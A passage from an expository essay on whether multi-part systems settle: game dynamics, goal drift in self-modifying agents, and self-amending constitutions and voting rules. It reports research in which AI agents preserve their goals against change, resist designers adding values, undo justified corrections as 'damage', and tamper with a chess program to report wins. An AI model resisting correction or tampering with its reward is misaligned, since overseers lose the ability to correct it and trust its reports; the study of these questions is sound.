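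A system made up of a planner, a world model and an evaluator is closer to the case of few parts with many options. In *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) find that, among games with a pure fixed point, the share that are unconnected tends to 100 per cent for two parts, about 1.3 per cent for three and 0.002 per cent for four as the number of options grows.

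### Random order and fixed rotation

In a connected game, a random order of turns is certain to reach a fixed point eventually. Heinrich and colleagues had observed this in simulations, but for games with more than two parts they could cite a proof only when each part has two options. The connectivity theorems cover many of the remaining cases. About 37 per cent of large random games have no pure fixed point, so a random order settles only in the other 63 per cent or so.

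A fixed rotation is much less likely to reach a fixed point, because it starts to repeat as soon as a part's turn comes with the other parts in the same combination as on one of its earlier turns. Let $q$ be the smallest number of such combinations possible for any part. As in the birthday problem, a repeat typically comes after about $\sqrt{q}$ rounds. Each round has roughly a $1/q$ chance of reaching a fixed point, so the overall chance is roughly $1/\sqrt{q}$.

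In simulations by Heinrich and colleagues, games with the same $q$ settled about equally often. Three parts with ten options each have a $q$ of 100, so they should settle about as often as two parts with a hundred options each, which is about 18 per cent of the time.

Heinrich and colleagues also tried schedules between these extremes, in which three parts repeat a longer, randomly generated sequence of turns. With longer sequences, the system settled more often but took more turns to do so.

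Connectedness also lets a designer steer a game from any unsettled state to any fixed point by choosing the order of turns, as Johnston and colleagues point out. Each part approves every change it makes along the way, so these approvals do very little to determine which fixed point the system reaches.

All these figures count every pattern of preferences equally. Potential games make up almost none of that count, although congestion, which gives rise to them, is common in practice. The theorems also don't establish how quickly the parts settle. Johnston and colleagues study a rule in which each part independently either best-responds or stays put at random, and they expect it to take exponentially long to settle.

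### Parts that ignore each other's scores

Other rules besides best response also fail in some games. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) studied "uncoupled" processes, in which the way a part changes does not depend on how the other parts are scored. Best response is uncoupled because it uses only the part's own score and the others' current versions. The processes they studied are deterministic and move continuously according to the current state. They proved that no uncoupled process of this kind is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, even if the game has only one.

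A later theorem covers step-by-step rules that may use chance. It comes from work by Hart and Mas-Colell and by Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues, and makes the following assumptions:

- There are at least three parts, with at least two options each, or three options each if there are exactly three parts.
- The game has no ties and has at least one pure fixed point.
- Each part's next version depends only on its own score function and the latest state, by a rule that never changes.
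- From every start, the system must reach a pure fixed point with probability 1 and stay there.

No rule can meet these conditions in every such game. In one game, there may be a state where part $j$ could improve and every other part is already at its best response. A second game can differ only in $j$'s scores, chosen so that this state is its only fixed point. In the second game, a successful rule must keep every part still at this state. The other parts' rules do not use $j$'s score, so those parts must also stay still at this state in the first game.

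The theorem then requires a game with a loop of such states, where only one part can improve at each state. If every part has two options, the part that can improve must either stay or move along the loop, so the system never leaves the loop, even if the game has a fixed point elsewhere.

Hart and Mas-Colell prove in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006) that random experimentation is enough to escape this trap if the parts can recall the last two states. In one such rule, a part keeps its current option if the last two states were identical and that option is its best response. Otherwise it picks an option at random. Even a part at its best response can therefore move when the last two states differ, since the system may not have settled. Once a fixed point has occurred twice in a row, every part stays.

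This rule is a blind search. With three parts, ten options each and one fixed point, the parts must land on the one right state out of a thousand twice in a row, which takes about a million attempts on average. The parts also pick at random, without regard to their own scores, so a judge that accepts only improvements would block many of the picks.

The verdict also changes with the strictness of the guarantee. Johnston and colleagues give an overview of what is possible in games without ties that have a pure fixed point:

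| What a part's rule may use, besides chance | Guarantee | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| own score function, latest state | settles for good in every game | no |
| own score function, last two states | settles for good in every game | yes |
| own score function, latest state | settles for good in all but a small share of large games | yes |
| only its own past options and results | settles for good in every game | no |
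| only its own past options and results | is at a fixed point nearly all the time in every game | yes |

The last row refers to a method by Peyton Young that never stops experimenting. The designer can bring the share of time it spends at fixed points as close to 100% as they like, but it always leaves them again.

### Low regret without settling

Designers of learning algorithms often ask for something weaker than equilibrium. A part's regret is the average amount by which its best single choice in hindsight, pure or mixed, would have outscored what it actually did:

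$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(t) = \max_{p}\ \frac{1}{t}\int_0^t \Big[J_i\big(p; x_{-i}(s)\big) - J_i\big(x(s)\big)\Big]\,ds .$$

A no-regret algorithm makes the limit of this quantity zero or less, whatever the other parts do. One large family of these algorithms is follow the regularised leader. Each part keeps a running total of what each option would have scored so far. It then chooses the probabilities that maximise its expected total minus a penalty that keeps it from switching entirely to the option with the highest total.

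Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, study two parts with opposed scores that both learn this way in continuous time. Each part's regret is at most a constant divided by $t$, which is better than the usual guarantee. But if the game has an equilibrium that mixes all the options, the system does not settle. From almost every start, it returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often.

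The opposed toy shows how. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which the two parts choose 1, and let both use the standard entropy penalty. The product

$$x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$$

then never changes. From $x = 0.9$ and $y = 0.5$ it is 0.0225, whereas at the equilibrium, where both probabilities are one half, it would be 0.0625. The system therefore cannot reach the equilibrium, and both probabilities swing between 0.1 and 0.9 forever. Meanwhile, each part's regret from this start is at most $2.2/t$.

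In the general proof, a cloud of starting points keeps its volume as it moves, because an option's score does not depend on the part's own probabilities. Position here is measured by the differences between the running totals. A conserved quantity like the product above keeps the cloud within bounds. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that almost every point in such a system must keep returning close to where it started.

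The two parts may use different penalties, and the result extends to networks of parts in which each connected pair has opposed scores. If no equilibrium of a two-part game mixes all the options, the options that appear in no equilibrium die out, and the system keeps moving among the rest. The system is certain to settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure.

An engineer therefore cannot use regret to determine whether a system has settled. In Shapley's game, a part that goes round the six-state loop scores 1/2 on average, while playing any single option every round would have scored 1/3 against the same opponent. Its regret is −1/6, so it passes the no-regret test even though it cycles forever.

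The time average is no better a guide, because the system acts on its current state, and a later swing the other way doesn't undo what it did. When $x$ is 0.9 in the opposed toy, the other part can limit part 1's score to 0.1, even though part 1's time average, an even mix, would guarantee it 0.5.

Replacing each part's current version with its average can lower every part's score. On Shapley's loop, each part's average is an even mix of its three options. If the parts drew from these mixes independently, each would score 1/3 instead of the 1/2 it gets by cycling, because averaging each part separately discards the coordination between them.

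In games where scores are neither shared nor opposed, the average of play may not be a Nash equilibrium. Low regret guarantees only that the record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no part could do better on average by committing to one option in advance. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a proof by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk that such a record may consist entirely of options that are each worse than some alternative, whatever the other parts do.

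### Rules that use every part's score

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorems don't apply to a rule that takes all the scores into account, but a different result limits such rules. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) covers any rule that is deterministic, depends only on the current state and varies continuously with it. Its counterexample is a game by Kohlberg and Mertens. Each cell below gives part 1's score and then part 2's.

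| | Part 2: option 1 | Part 2: option 2 | Part 2: option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1: option 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Part 1: option 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Part 1: option 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine states are pure equilibria. Moving from (1,1) to (1,3), (2,3), (2,2), (3,2), (3,1) and back to (1,1) changes one part's option at each step and leaves that part's score the same. All mixtures between consecutive states are equilibria too, so the six states and these mixtures form a closed ring.

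A rule that drew every starting state to the ring of equilibria would have to shrink the space of all mixed states, which has no hole, continuously onto the ring, which has one. That is topologically impossible, so under any rule some starting states never converge to the ring.

The theorem uses a strict definition of convergence, under which the equilibria must be the only states the system can keep returning to, even with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, explain that this definition treats the whole ring as a single destination, and that the theorem fails without this requirement. A rule that moves straight toward one chosen equilibrium reaches it from every starting point in any game.

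The Kohlberg–Mertens game also depends on exact ties, which almost no game has. But Milionis and colleagues prove a version of the result for approximate equilibria, in which no part could gain more than a small amount by changing. When scores run from 0 to 1, their method works for amounts up to about 0.09. This version also holds for a region of nearby games without exact ties.

To head straight for an equilibrium, a system must first find one. PPAD is the class of problems that can be reduced to finding a Nash equilibrium, and P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. If the two classes differ, as most researchers expect, no program can find equilibria in polynomial time for all games.

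Biggar and colleagues therefore ask whether there is a rule that always converges and whose individual steps are easy to compute. The hardness of finding equilibria does not immediately exclude one, because the rule might take exponentially many easy steps. They prove three conditional results:

- If the steps of a straight-line rule were easy to compute in every game, P would equal PPAD. A program could compute the direction of one step and then search that line for an equilibrium, which can be done in polynomial time.
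- A more elaborate rule divides the space into regions, each with its own equilibrium to aim for. If its steps were always easy to compute, two other classes that researchers expect to differ, NP and RP, would be equal.
- Suppose any convergent rule had easy steps and also an easily computed measure of progress that improved at every step until equilibrium. PPAD would then equal a smaller class called CLS, which is also widely believed to be different.

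The last result concerns the kind of gauge that a shared score or a known potential already provides. If the belief about CLS is right, no rule with easy steps can provide such a gauge for every game.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if some rule converges in every game and its steps are easy to compute, then P equals PPAD, even if the rule has no measure of progress. They leave the conjecture open but show why one common method of proof is unlikely to work. In this method, a prover tries to find an equilibrium by asking for the rule's step at various states. An adversary can answer with tiny steps from a well-known rule, which the prover could have computed alone. The adversary can then always describe a convergent rule that fits every answer, so the prover has learned nothing about where the equilibria are.

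## When the standard of judgement is one of the parts

In all these games the payoffs stay fixed. A system that can revise its own goal evaluator can also change the payoffs, and small revisions that each look harmless can add up to a large change. An agent that evaluates its whole future by its present goals would refuse to start such a series, but a system that changes part by part may have no component that makes this evaluation.

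### The arithmetic of drift

Let $s$ be the current standard, starting at 0. In each round, the system's behaviour moves beyond $s$ by a distance $b$ that is within the evaluator's tolerance. This behaviour then becomes the evaluator's new standard. Each change is only $b$ relative to the current standard, but after $n$ rounds the standard has moved by $nb$. If $b = 0.1$, the standard reaches 10 after a hundred rounds.

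The steps add up like this only if they share a direction. If each step is equally likely to go either way, the typical distance after $n$ rounds is about $b\sqrt{n}$, which is 1 after a hundred rounds. Drift requires a steady bias, such as the penalty on effort that made the planner fall short of its target every time.

Suppose now that each reset keeps a weight $w$ on the original standard:

$$s \leftarrow (1-w)(s+b).$$

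The standard stops moving when the two sides are equal, at a distance of

$$s = \frac{(1-w)\,b}{w}.$$

For $b = 0.1$ and $w = 0.1$ this is 0.9. The pull towards the original grows with distance while the push stays the same, so the two eventually balance. A weight of 0.01 also stops the drift, but only at 9.9.

The weight has to be on the original standard. If it is on the latest standard instead, the rule becomes $s \leftarrow s + (1-w)b$, which only slows the drift from 0.1 to 0.09 per round. (In reflective equilibrium, faithfulness to initial commitments differs from faithfulness to the latest ones in the same way.) If the new standard is instead the average of the original standard and all behaviour so far, it moves by $b/(n+1)$ in round $n$, so it drifts more and more slowly but without limit.

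| Rule for the new standard, with $b = 0.1$ | After 10 rounds | After 100 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest behaviour | 1.0 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 90% latest behaviour, 10% latest standard | 0.9 | 9 | 9,000 |
| Average of the original standard and all behaviour so far | 0.20 | 0.42 | 1.11 |
| 90% latest behaviour, 10% original standard | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For about the first twelve thousand rounds, the average stays closer to the original than the anchored standard does. A shorter experiment would therefore make the average look better, even though it eventually drifts without limit.

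### Gandhi and the pills

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) tells the same process as a story. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. Gandhi is a pacifist, so he refuses. The person then offers him the same sum for a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He accepts because he would still be very much a pacifist and could give the money to charity, and then he gets the same offer again.

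Alexander supposes that each pill removes 1 per cent of Gandhi's original reluctance to murder, and that every version of Gandhi is comfortable losing up to 5 per cent more. The original Gandhi would stop at 95 per cent. But after one pill, the Gandhi who decides is at 99 per cent and is comfortable going down to 94. The limit drops with every pill, and after a hundred pills he has no reluctance left.

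Gandhi could refuse the first pill, but that means turning down a million dollars to avoid a barely noticeable change. Alexander's remedy is to commit to a limit in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The strength of the oath depends on how much the later Gandhi still cares about it. The arrangement with the friend is more reliable because the pills don't affect the friend. The limit of five is arbitrary, but that matters little as long as the later Gandhi, who would rather draw the line at 90 per cent, cannot change it.

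The passing of time can change the person judging, even without a pill. Alexander describes planning to stop a computer game at midnight, deciding at midnight to play for ten more minutes, deciding the same at 12:10, and still playing at sunrise.

### An agent that looks ahead

The original Gandhi could have predicted where the pills would lead. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, which score each outcome by how desirable it is. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, its later self would work against everything it now values. An agent that foresees this will reject the change.

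Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a version of this claim. At each step, the agent's policy chooses an action and the policy that will make the next choice. It picks the pair with the highest expected utility, discounting each later step by a further factor $\gamma$ below 1, and it replaces itself only for a strict improvement. If another policy were strictly better, it would have to do better than the original after some next observation. But the original would choose the best available pair at that point too, so this is impossible, and the policy always keeps itself.

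Everitt and colleagues point out that this shows only that one optimal policy does not modify itself, and that other optimal policies might break ties differently. In their own model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the next utility function or policy, and the result depends on how the agent values its future. They compare three kinds of agent.

- A hedonistic agent grades each future step by the utility function it will have by then, so it maximises the expected value of $\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_{k+1}$.
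- An ignorant agent grades every step by its present function, $u_t$, but predicts that its present policy will keep choosing the actions, even after a modification.
- A realistic agent also uses $u_t$, and it correctly predicts what its modified successors will do.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, one command sets the agent's utility function to a constant 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent earns 0.5 per step with its current play, a successor with no interest in chess would earn 0.1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

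| Agent | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of using the bug | What Everitt and colleagues prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Always choosing the constant function is optimal |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | The choice of successor makes no difference to the value, so the agent may adopt a harmful one |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Every successor the agent actually adopts acts optimally by the original function |

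The hedonistic and ignorant agents can perform arbitrarily badly when judged by the original function. The realistic agent may still modify itself in harmless ways, for instance to run faster. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches, and it doesn't prevent the agent from tampering with the chess program to make it report wins.

The theorem also assumes that the world does not react to the modification itself. Gandhi's payment violates this assumption, and changing a goal can serve that goal in other cases too. Omohundro mentions an agent that adopts a desire to retaliate even when doing so harms it, and reveals this desire to a rival as a deterrent. Hibbard's proof excludes this case by assuming that nothing in the environment can read the agent's program.

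In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires is biased towards preserving them, but also describes an exception with two buttons. Pressing the left button makes the agent want only to press the right one as often as possible, and pressing the right button does the reverse. An agent that now wants to press the left button should press it, even though this changes its goal. It then wants to press the right button, which restores the first goal. The agent's goals therefore cycle even though it understands exactly what will happen.

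### One judge for the whole future

In the theorem about realistic agents, the agent uses its original utility function to evaluate the whole future, including everything its successors do. The proof works because a successor that would act badly by that function lowers the value of the action that appoints it, so the agent rejects that successor before it can appoint successors of its own.

Part-by-part judging does not provide such a judge. The judge scores a new planner with the world model and evaluator held fixed, although both will change later. This resembles the ignorant agent's mistake of predicting the future as if a modification had no effect on later choices. If the system accepts a new evaluator because that evaluator scores current plans higher, it makes the hedonistic agent's mistake instead.

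The drift example shows how far the two kinds of judging can diverge. Let the penalty for behaviour be its squared distance from the standard. Without an anchor and with $b = 0.1$, the penalty in each of a hundred rounds is 0.01 by the standard then in force, or 1 in total. By the original standard, the total penalty for the same behaviour is more than 3,300. An agent that computed this total in advance would refuse the first reset, since keeping the standard at 0 would limit the total to 1. The judges in the rotation each consider only the next change, so none of them has reason to refuse.

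A designer could keep a copy of the original evaluator and use it to grade the predicted results of many rounds together. This requires predicting how later versions of every part will behave, but a system may be unable to prove what a more capable successor will do. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* treats the survival of goals over long sequences of revisions as an open question for improvement mechanisms built on language models.

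### Small errors by an agent that looks ahead

The theorem about realistic agents also requires perfect choices. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose choice may fall short of the best expected discounted utility by up to $\varepsilon$. They call it an $\varepsilon$-optimiser. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so the most the agent can earn in total is $1/(1-\gamma)$. They prove that by step $t$, the expected loss from then on, compared with keeping the initial policy, is at most

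$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Because of discounting, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the first step. If the first choice is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, then $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ can be at most $\varepsilon$. The permitted loss $\delta$ therefore grows exponentially with $t$ until it reaches the largest possible loss, so the bound barely restricts losses in the distant future.

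Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this bound. In their example, action 1 always earns 1 and action 0 always earns nothing. Each policy in a long chain selects the next. The early policies choose action 1, and all later ones choose action 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a thousandth of the maximum, the switch can come at step 67. Discounted to the first step, the whole loss is less than 0.01, even though the agent loses everything it could still have earned from step 67 on.

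The utility function in this example never changes, and the first choice takes the entire future into account. The agent goes wrong because discounting shrinks a large but distant loss until it fits within the small error the agent is permitted. A more patient agent takes longer to go wrong. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error again a thousandth of the maximum, the switch comes at step 689 at the earliest.

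Imperfect knowledge has milder effects if the agent optimises perfectly. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, the agent can lose at most 0.2 out of 10 if its utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, and at most about 1.65 if its predictions are off by up to 0.01 in probability. Neither limit grows with time, nor does the limit for an agent that discounts the future too heavily. Such an agent consistently optimises a slightly wrong target and never adopts a successor that looks worse by that target.

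These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that real agents will deteriorate this fast. Their model allows any self-modification at any time and has no human operators who could correct the agent. If the designers care less about later steps, the loss is as small as the agent calculated. The loss is a problem if they care about the long run and discounted later steps only to make the computation manageable. Telling the agent about its own limits does not necessarily help, because its reasoning about them can contain the same error.

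### Making each revision smaller than the last

Goal revision can also settle without a perfect agent if each revision brings different possible goals closer together. A map $F$ is a contraction if there is a number $c$ below 1 such that

$$d(F(x), F(y)) \leq c\, d(x,y)$$

for all states $x$ and $y$, where $d$ measures distance. The contraction mapping theorem states that such a map has exactly one fixed point and that repeating it from any start leads there. (The space must be complete, which means that it contains the limits of all sequences whose members get arbitrarily close together.) The anchored drift rule is a contraction with $c = 1-w$. Without the anchor, the rule $s \leftarrow s+b$ keeps all distances the same and has no fixed point. The theorem also limits how far the process can travel, to the length of its first step divided by $1-c$. For the anchored rule this is 0.09/0.1,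 which gives the same 0.9 as before.

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes to give a self-modifying system a metagoal, a goal about how its goals may change. If $G(t)$ stands for its goals at time $t$, and $N$ is the interval between comparisons, the metagoal is

$$d\big(G(t+N), G(t)\big) < c\, d\big(G(t), G(t-N)\big).$$

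Each revision must be at most $c$ times the size of the one before, where $c$ is less than 1. If the first has size 0.1 and $c$ is 0.9, the revisions add up to at most 1, so the goals cannot drift without limit.

This condition is weaker than the theorem's, because it compares successive steps of one system, while a contraction must bring any two starting states closer together. Suppose two systems have goals at 0 and 10, and both take the same steps to the right, each a little less than nine tenths as long as the last. Both satisfy the metagoal and settle, but they remain 10 apart. The metagoal makes the goals settle without determining where, and a large first step permits a large total change. Goertzel argues informally that a system that pursues the metagoal would also become contractive on average, but only sketches the proofs.

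A real system could hardly satisfy the inequality all the time. With the same numbers, the fiftieth revision after the first must be smaller than about 0.0005, so an ordinary random disturbance would violate the inequality. Goertzel expects this and applies the theorem to probability distributions over states, so that a fixed point is a stable pattern of small fluctuations. This approach also fails if disturbances push goals apart faster than the metagoal pulls them together, or if rare shocks are large enough to dominate the average. The system may also devote too little effort to the metagoal, or find modifications that gradually get around it.

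Goals can converge by one metric while drifting in some aspect that the metric leaves out. Goertzel also considers systems that may revise the metagoal and the metric, provided that those revisions shrink too. To argue that everything settles in this case, he introduces a "super-metric" that never changes and that the system itself does not use, so the argument still relies on a fixed measure. It also has to assume that steps which shrink by the system's changing metric shrink by the fixed one.

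For systems whose goals should keep developing, Goertzel suggests a different metagoal, which steers the amount of change per interval towards a chosen target. This prevents sudden jumps but not drift. A target of 0.1 per interval allows the goals to move by 10 over a hundred intervals, as in the drift example without an anchor.

*Goals That Grow Back* (Goertzel, 2026) adds a repair process. Its test for whether a system really has a goal is to delete the goal's explicit statement and see whether the system's memories and habits regenerate it. Repair moves the system back towards its goal between modifications, while each modification and any accidental damage push it away. If repair removes a fraction $w$ of the distance to the goal and each push adds at most $b$, the anchored rule applies again, and a distance that starts below $(1-w)b/w$ never exceeds that value after repair. If the pushes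 outpace repair, the values can disappear in a finite number of steps that each look fine.

A system that repairs itself well can therefore accept larger changes if it allows more time between them. Goertzel proposes measuring recovery by damaging copies of a system in a sandbox, but had not run these experiments when describing them. One reader objected that such a system measures only how far it has moved from its current goal, so it could treat a justified correction as damage and undo it.

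### The case for letting goals change

The same objection applies to every anchor. Armstrong (2015) notes in *Motivated Value Selection* that most values would lead an agent to block further changes to its values. This is a serious problem for an agent that is supposed to learn its values while it acts, because the values it has partly learned already influence how it learns the rest. Everitt and colleagues point out that if learning works by changing the utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

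The drift example can also show how an anchor hinders correction. Suppose the original standard is wrong and the right one is at 2. In each round, new evidence moves the standard a tenth of the remaining way. Without an anchor, it converges to 2. With a weight of 0.1 on the original, it stops at 0.95, less than halfway. Reducing the weight to 0.01 lets it reach 1.82, but a steady bias of 0.1 per round would then carry it to 9.9. No single weight is good at both stopping drift and allowing correction, because the rule pulls the standard back towards the original whether evidence or bias moved it.

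It would help to distinguish the reasons a standard might change. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work, contrasts learning more about what is right with taking a pill that changes what one thinks is right. People can correct their mistakes about what is right, but a pill that makes someone approve of murder does not make murder right. Gandhi's pills change his judgement without giving him any reason to change it. Goertzel was sure at 18 that having children would interfere too much with research. He now has five children and still does research, so his change of goal at least came with evidence about the original worry.

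One way to build this distinction into an agent is to fix how it learns and let its conclusions change. Hibbard describes a proposal by Daniel Dewey in which the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and updates the probability of each as it makes observations. If the pool and the updating rule belong to the agent's fixed goal, new evidence can change what it pursues without changing that goal, so it has no reason to stop learning. The pool and the rule are then the anchor, so if the right utility function is missing from the pool, evidence cannot lead the agent to it, and the agent will resist designers who try to add it.

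## Rules that decide on their own replacement

In constitutions and clubs, the current rules determine who may change the rules, and a change can give that power to someone else. According to *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025), Peter Suber saw a paradox in a rule that authorizes its own amendment, and invented Nomic, a game in which changing the rules is a move. Economists have asked which rules would last. In their models, only people's power changes. Their preferences stay the same, whereas Gandhi's pills changed what he wanted.

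### A monarchy that refuses to reform

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2012) set out a general model in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*. In the model, a society is always in one of finitely many states. Each state determines what each member receives per period and which coalitions are "winning", meaning strong enough to move the society to another state. Members care almost as much about later periods as about the present one.

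Their leading example has an elite, a middle class and three states. The payoffs below are made up, but they follow the order of preference in the example.

| State | Who can change it | Elite's payoff | Middle class's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutism | elite | 6 | 2 |
| Constitutional monarchy | middle class | 10 | 6 |
| Democracy | middle class | 2 | 10 |

A short-sighted elite moves from absolutism to constitutional monarchy because its payoff rises from 6 to 10. The middle class then holds power and moves on to democracy, which reduces the elite's payoff to 2. Each change benefits the group that makes it, but the two together leave the elite worse off than at the start.

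A far-sighted elite also takes the second step into account. If each later period counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, keeping absolutism is worth $6/(1-\gamma)$ to the elite. Reform is worth $10 + 2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, because the elite gets 10 for one period and then 2 in every period of democracy after that. The elite therefore refuses reform if $\gamma$ is above one half. At $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, keeping absolutism is worth 60 and reform is worth 28.

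Both groups would gain from a lasting constitutional monarchy. The middle class would promise to stop there, but once it had power, nothing would force it to keep that promise.

### Finding the stable states

Acemoglu and his co-authors find the stable states by checking which states beat others. One state beats another if a winning coalition in the second state prefers the first.

1. Arrange the states so that no state is beaten by one that comes later.
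2. Mark the first state as stable, since nothing beats it.
3. Go through the rest in order. If no state already marked stable beats the current one, mark it as stable too. Otherwise society moves from it to a stable state that beats it. If there are several, society picks one that no winning coalition in the current state would trade for another of them.

In the example, democracy comes first and is stable. Constitutional monarchy comes next and is unstable, because society leaves it for democracy. Absolutism comes last and is stable, because the only system that beats it is constitutional monarchy, which is unstable.

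Absolutism lasts because constitutional monarchy, the one alternative the elite prefers, would give way to democracy. If a foreign power made democracy impossible, constitutional monarchy would become stable and the elite would adopt it at once. The example also shows that people may refuse a beneficial change because of what it would lead to.

Whether a state is stable can depend on states many steps away. Suppose the states form a chain, and whoever rules in each state prefers the next state to the current one but prefers the current one to everything after that. The last state is stable, so society leaves the one before it. The state before that is stable, because leaving it would lead to the last state. Stable and unstable states alternate in this way back to the start of the chain. Adding one more state at the far end makes every stable state unstable and every unstable state stable,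 however long the chain.

Clubs that can expel members follow the same logic. In an example from *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), also by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any group with more than half the total power can expel the rest, and those who remain share a prize in proportion to their power. Any two members could expel the third and take larger shares, but the stronger of the two would then hold more than half of the remaining power and expel the weaker, so the weaker refuses to join in. If there is a fourth member with a power of 10, the other three hold 12 of the 22 units and expel the fourth, because they know their group of three will last.

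But agents may refuse an improvement for reasons other than foresight. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), language-model agents that share a fishery write laws as short programs and vote on them. When there are too few fish for everyone, they draft laws that would save the group by removing members, but vote them down. Either reluctance to harm a member or fear of a later purge could explain these votes.

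### When majorities go in circles

The construction needs a state to put first, and such a state may not exist. Suppose three voters choose among options A, B and C, and any two voters can change the current option.

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 2 and 3 would replace A with C, voters 1 and 2 would replace C with B, and voters 1 and 3 would replace B with A. The voters who make each change approve of it, as in a best-response cycle.

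Patience does not help when majority preferences form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose A is stable. Then B is unstable, since a majority would leave it for A. Only B beats C, and B is unstable, so C is stable. But C beats A, so A cannot be stable. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so no option is stable. Yet this is also a contradiction, because if voters have no stable option to move to, the construction marks all three as stable.

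Acemoglu and his co-authors therefore assume that no such cycle of moves exists. They also assume that the preferences of a state's winning coalitions do not form a cycle among the states they prefer to it. To see why the second assumption is needed, add a fourth option, D, which everyone likes least, and let changes from A, B or C require unanimity. Each of those three is now stable, because the voter who likes it best will block any change. A majority can still leave D, but majorities prefer C to A, B to C and A to B, so the third step of the construction does not determine a destination.

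A further assumption is that any two winning coalitions in the same state share a member. Without it, two separate groups could pass opposite changes.

Cycles are impossible if people and states can be arranged along a line so that people farther to the right lean more towards states on the right, and moving the state to the right does not shift power to the left. Political questions such as the tax rate may fit this pattern, but a choice among three unrelated designs may not.

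### Voting rules put to their own vote

Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, study whether a voting rule would be replaced in a vote held under that same rule. A rule is a quota $s$, the number of votes needed to pass a change. It is self-stable if, for every other quota, fewer than $s$ voters prefer that quota to $s$. Each voter has a fixed probability of favouring change on future questions and wants the result to match their own opinion as often as possible.

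In one of their examples, four cautious voters favour change with probability 0.01 and six eager ones with probability 0.99. The eager voters like a quota of 4 best. If exactly four people support a proposal, any given eager voter is probably among them, but if only three do, the chance is slightly below one half. The cautious voters like a quota of 8 best. The middle column below follows from the model's formula.

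| Quota | How often an eager voter gets the result they want | Who can change the quota |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.00% | the four cautious voters, upwards |
| 5 | 98.95% | the six eager voters, downwards |
| 6 | 95.30% | the six eager voters, downwards |
| 7 | 4.71% | nobody |
| 8 | 1.06% | nobody |

Only quotas of 7 and 8 are self-stable. Suppose the quota is 6. The eager voters can lower it to 4 to win slightly more often. But the four cautious voters can then change the rule themselves, so they raise the quota to 8, and the six eager voters can never lower it again. Far-sighted eager voters would stop at 5, where they win almost as often and the cautious voters are one vote short of changing the rule. A quota of 5 is not self-stable, because the definition considers only the next vote, but far-sighted eager voters would keep it.

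Some societies have no self-stable quota. Barberà and Jackson give an example with five voters. Three of them favour change with probability 1/2, and the other two with probabilities 3/8 and 3/16. The first three vote to lower a quota of 3 to 2, and the other two can then raise it back to 3, so the quota can alternate forever. Such a cycle requires a quota below a majority. If the voters rule out those quotas in advance, at least one self-stable quota always exists.

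If the number of voters is odd and all are equally likely to favour change, simple majority is the only self-stable quota. This is true even if everyone is very cautious, because each voter is more likely to be on the larger side than the smaller.

Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, drops the requirement that all votes count equally. He considers rules that respect unanimous votes and under which extra support never defeats a proposal. Among these, only dictatorship maintains itself if each voter is equally likely to be for or against any proposal, independently of the others, and voters who are indifferent between two rules may vote either way.

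With three voters, majority rule can turn into dictatorship. Under majority rule, each voter gets the result they want three quarters of the time. Someone proposes a new rule, under which a motion passes if voter 1 or voter 2 supports it. Those two would still get what they want three quarters of the time, so they are indifferent and may vote for the new rule. Once it is in force, voter 1 can pass a motion to become dictator without anyone else's support.

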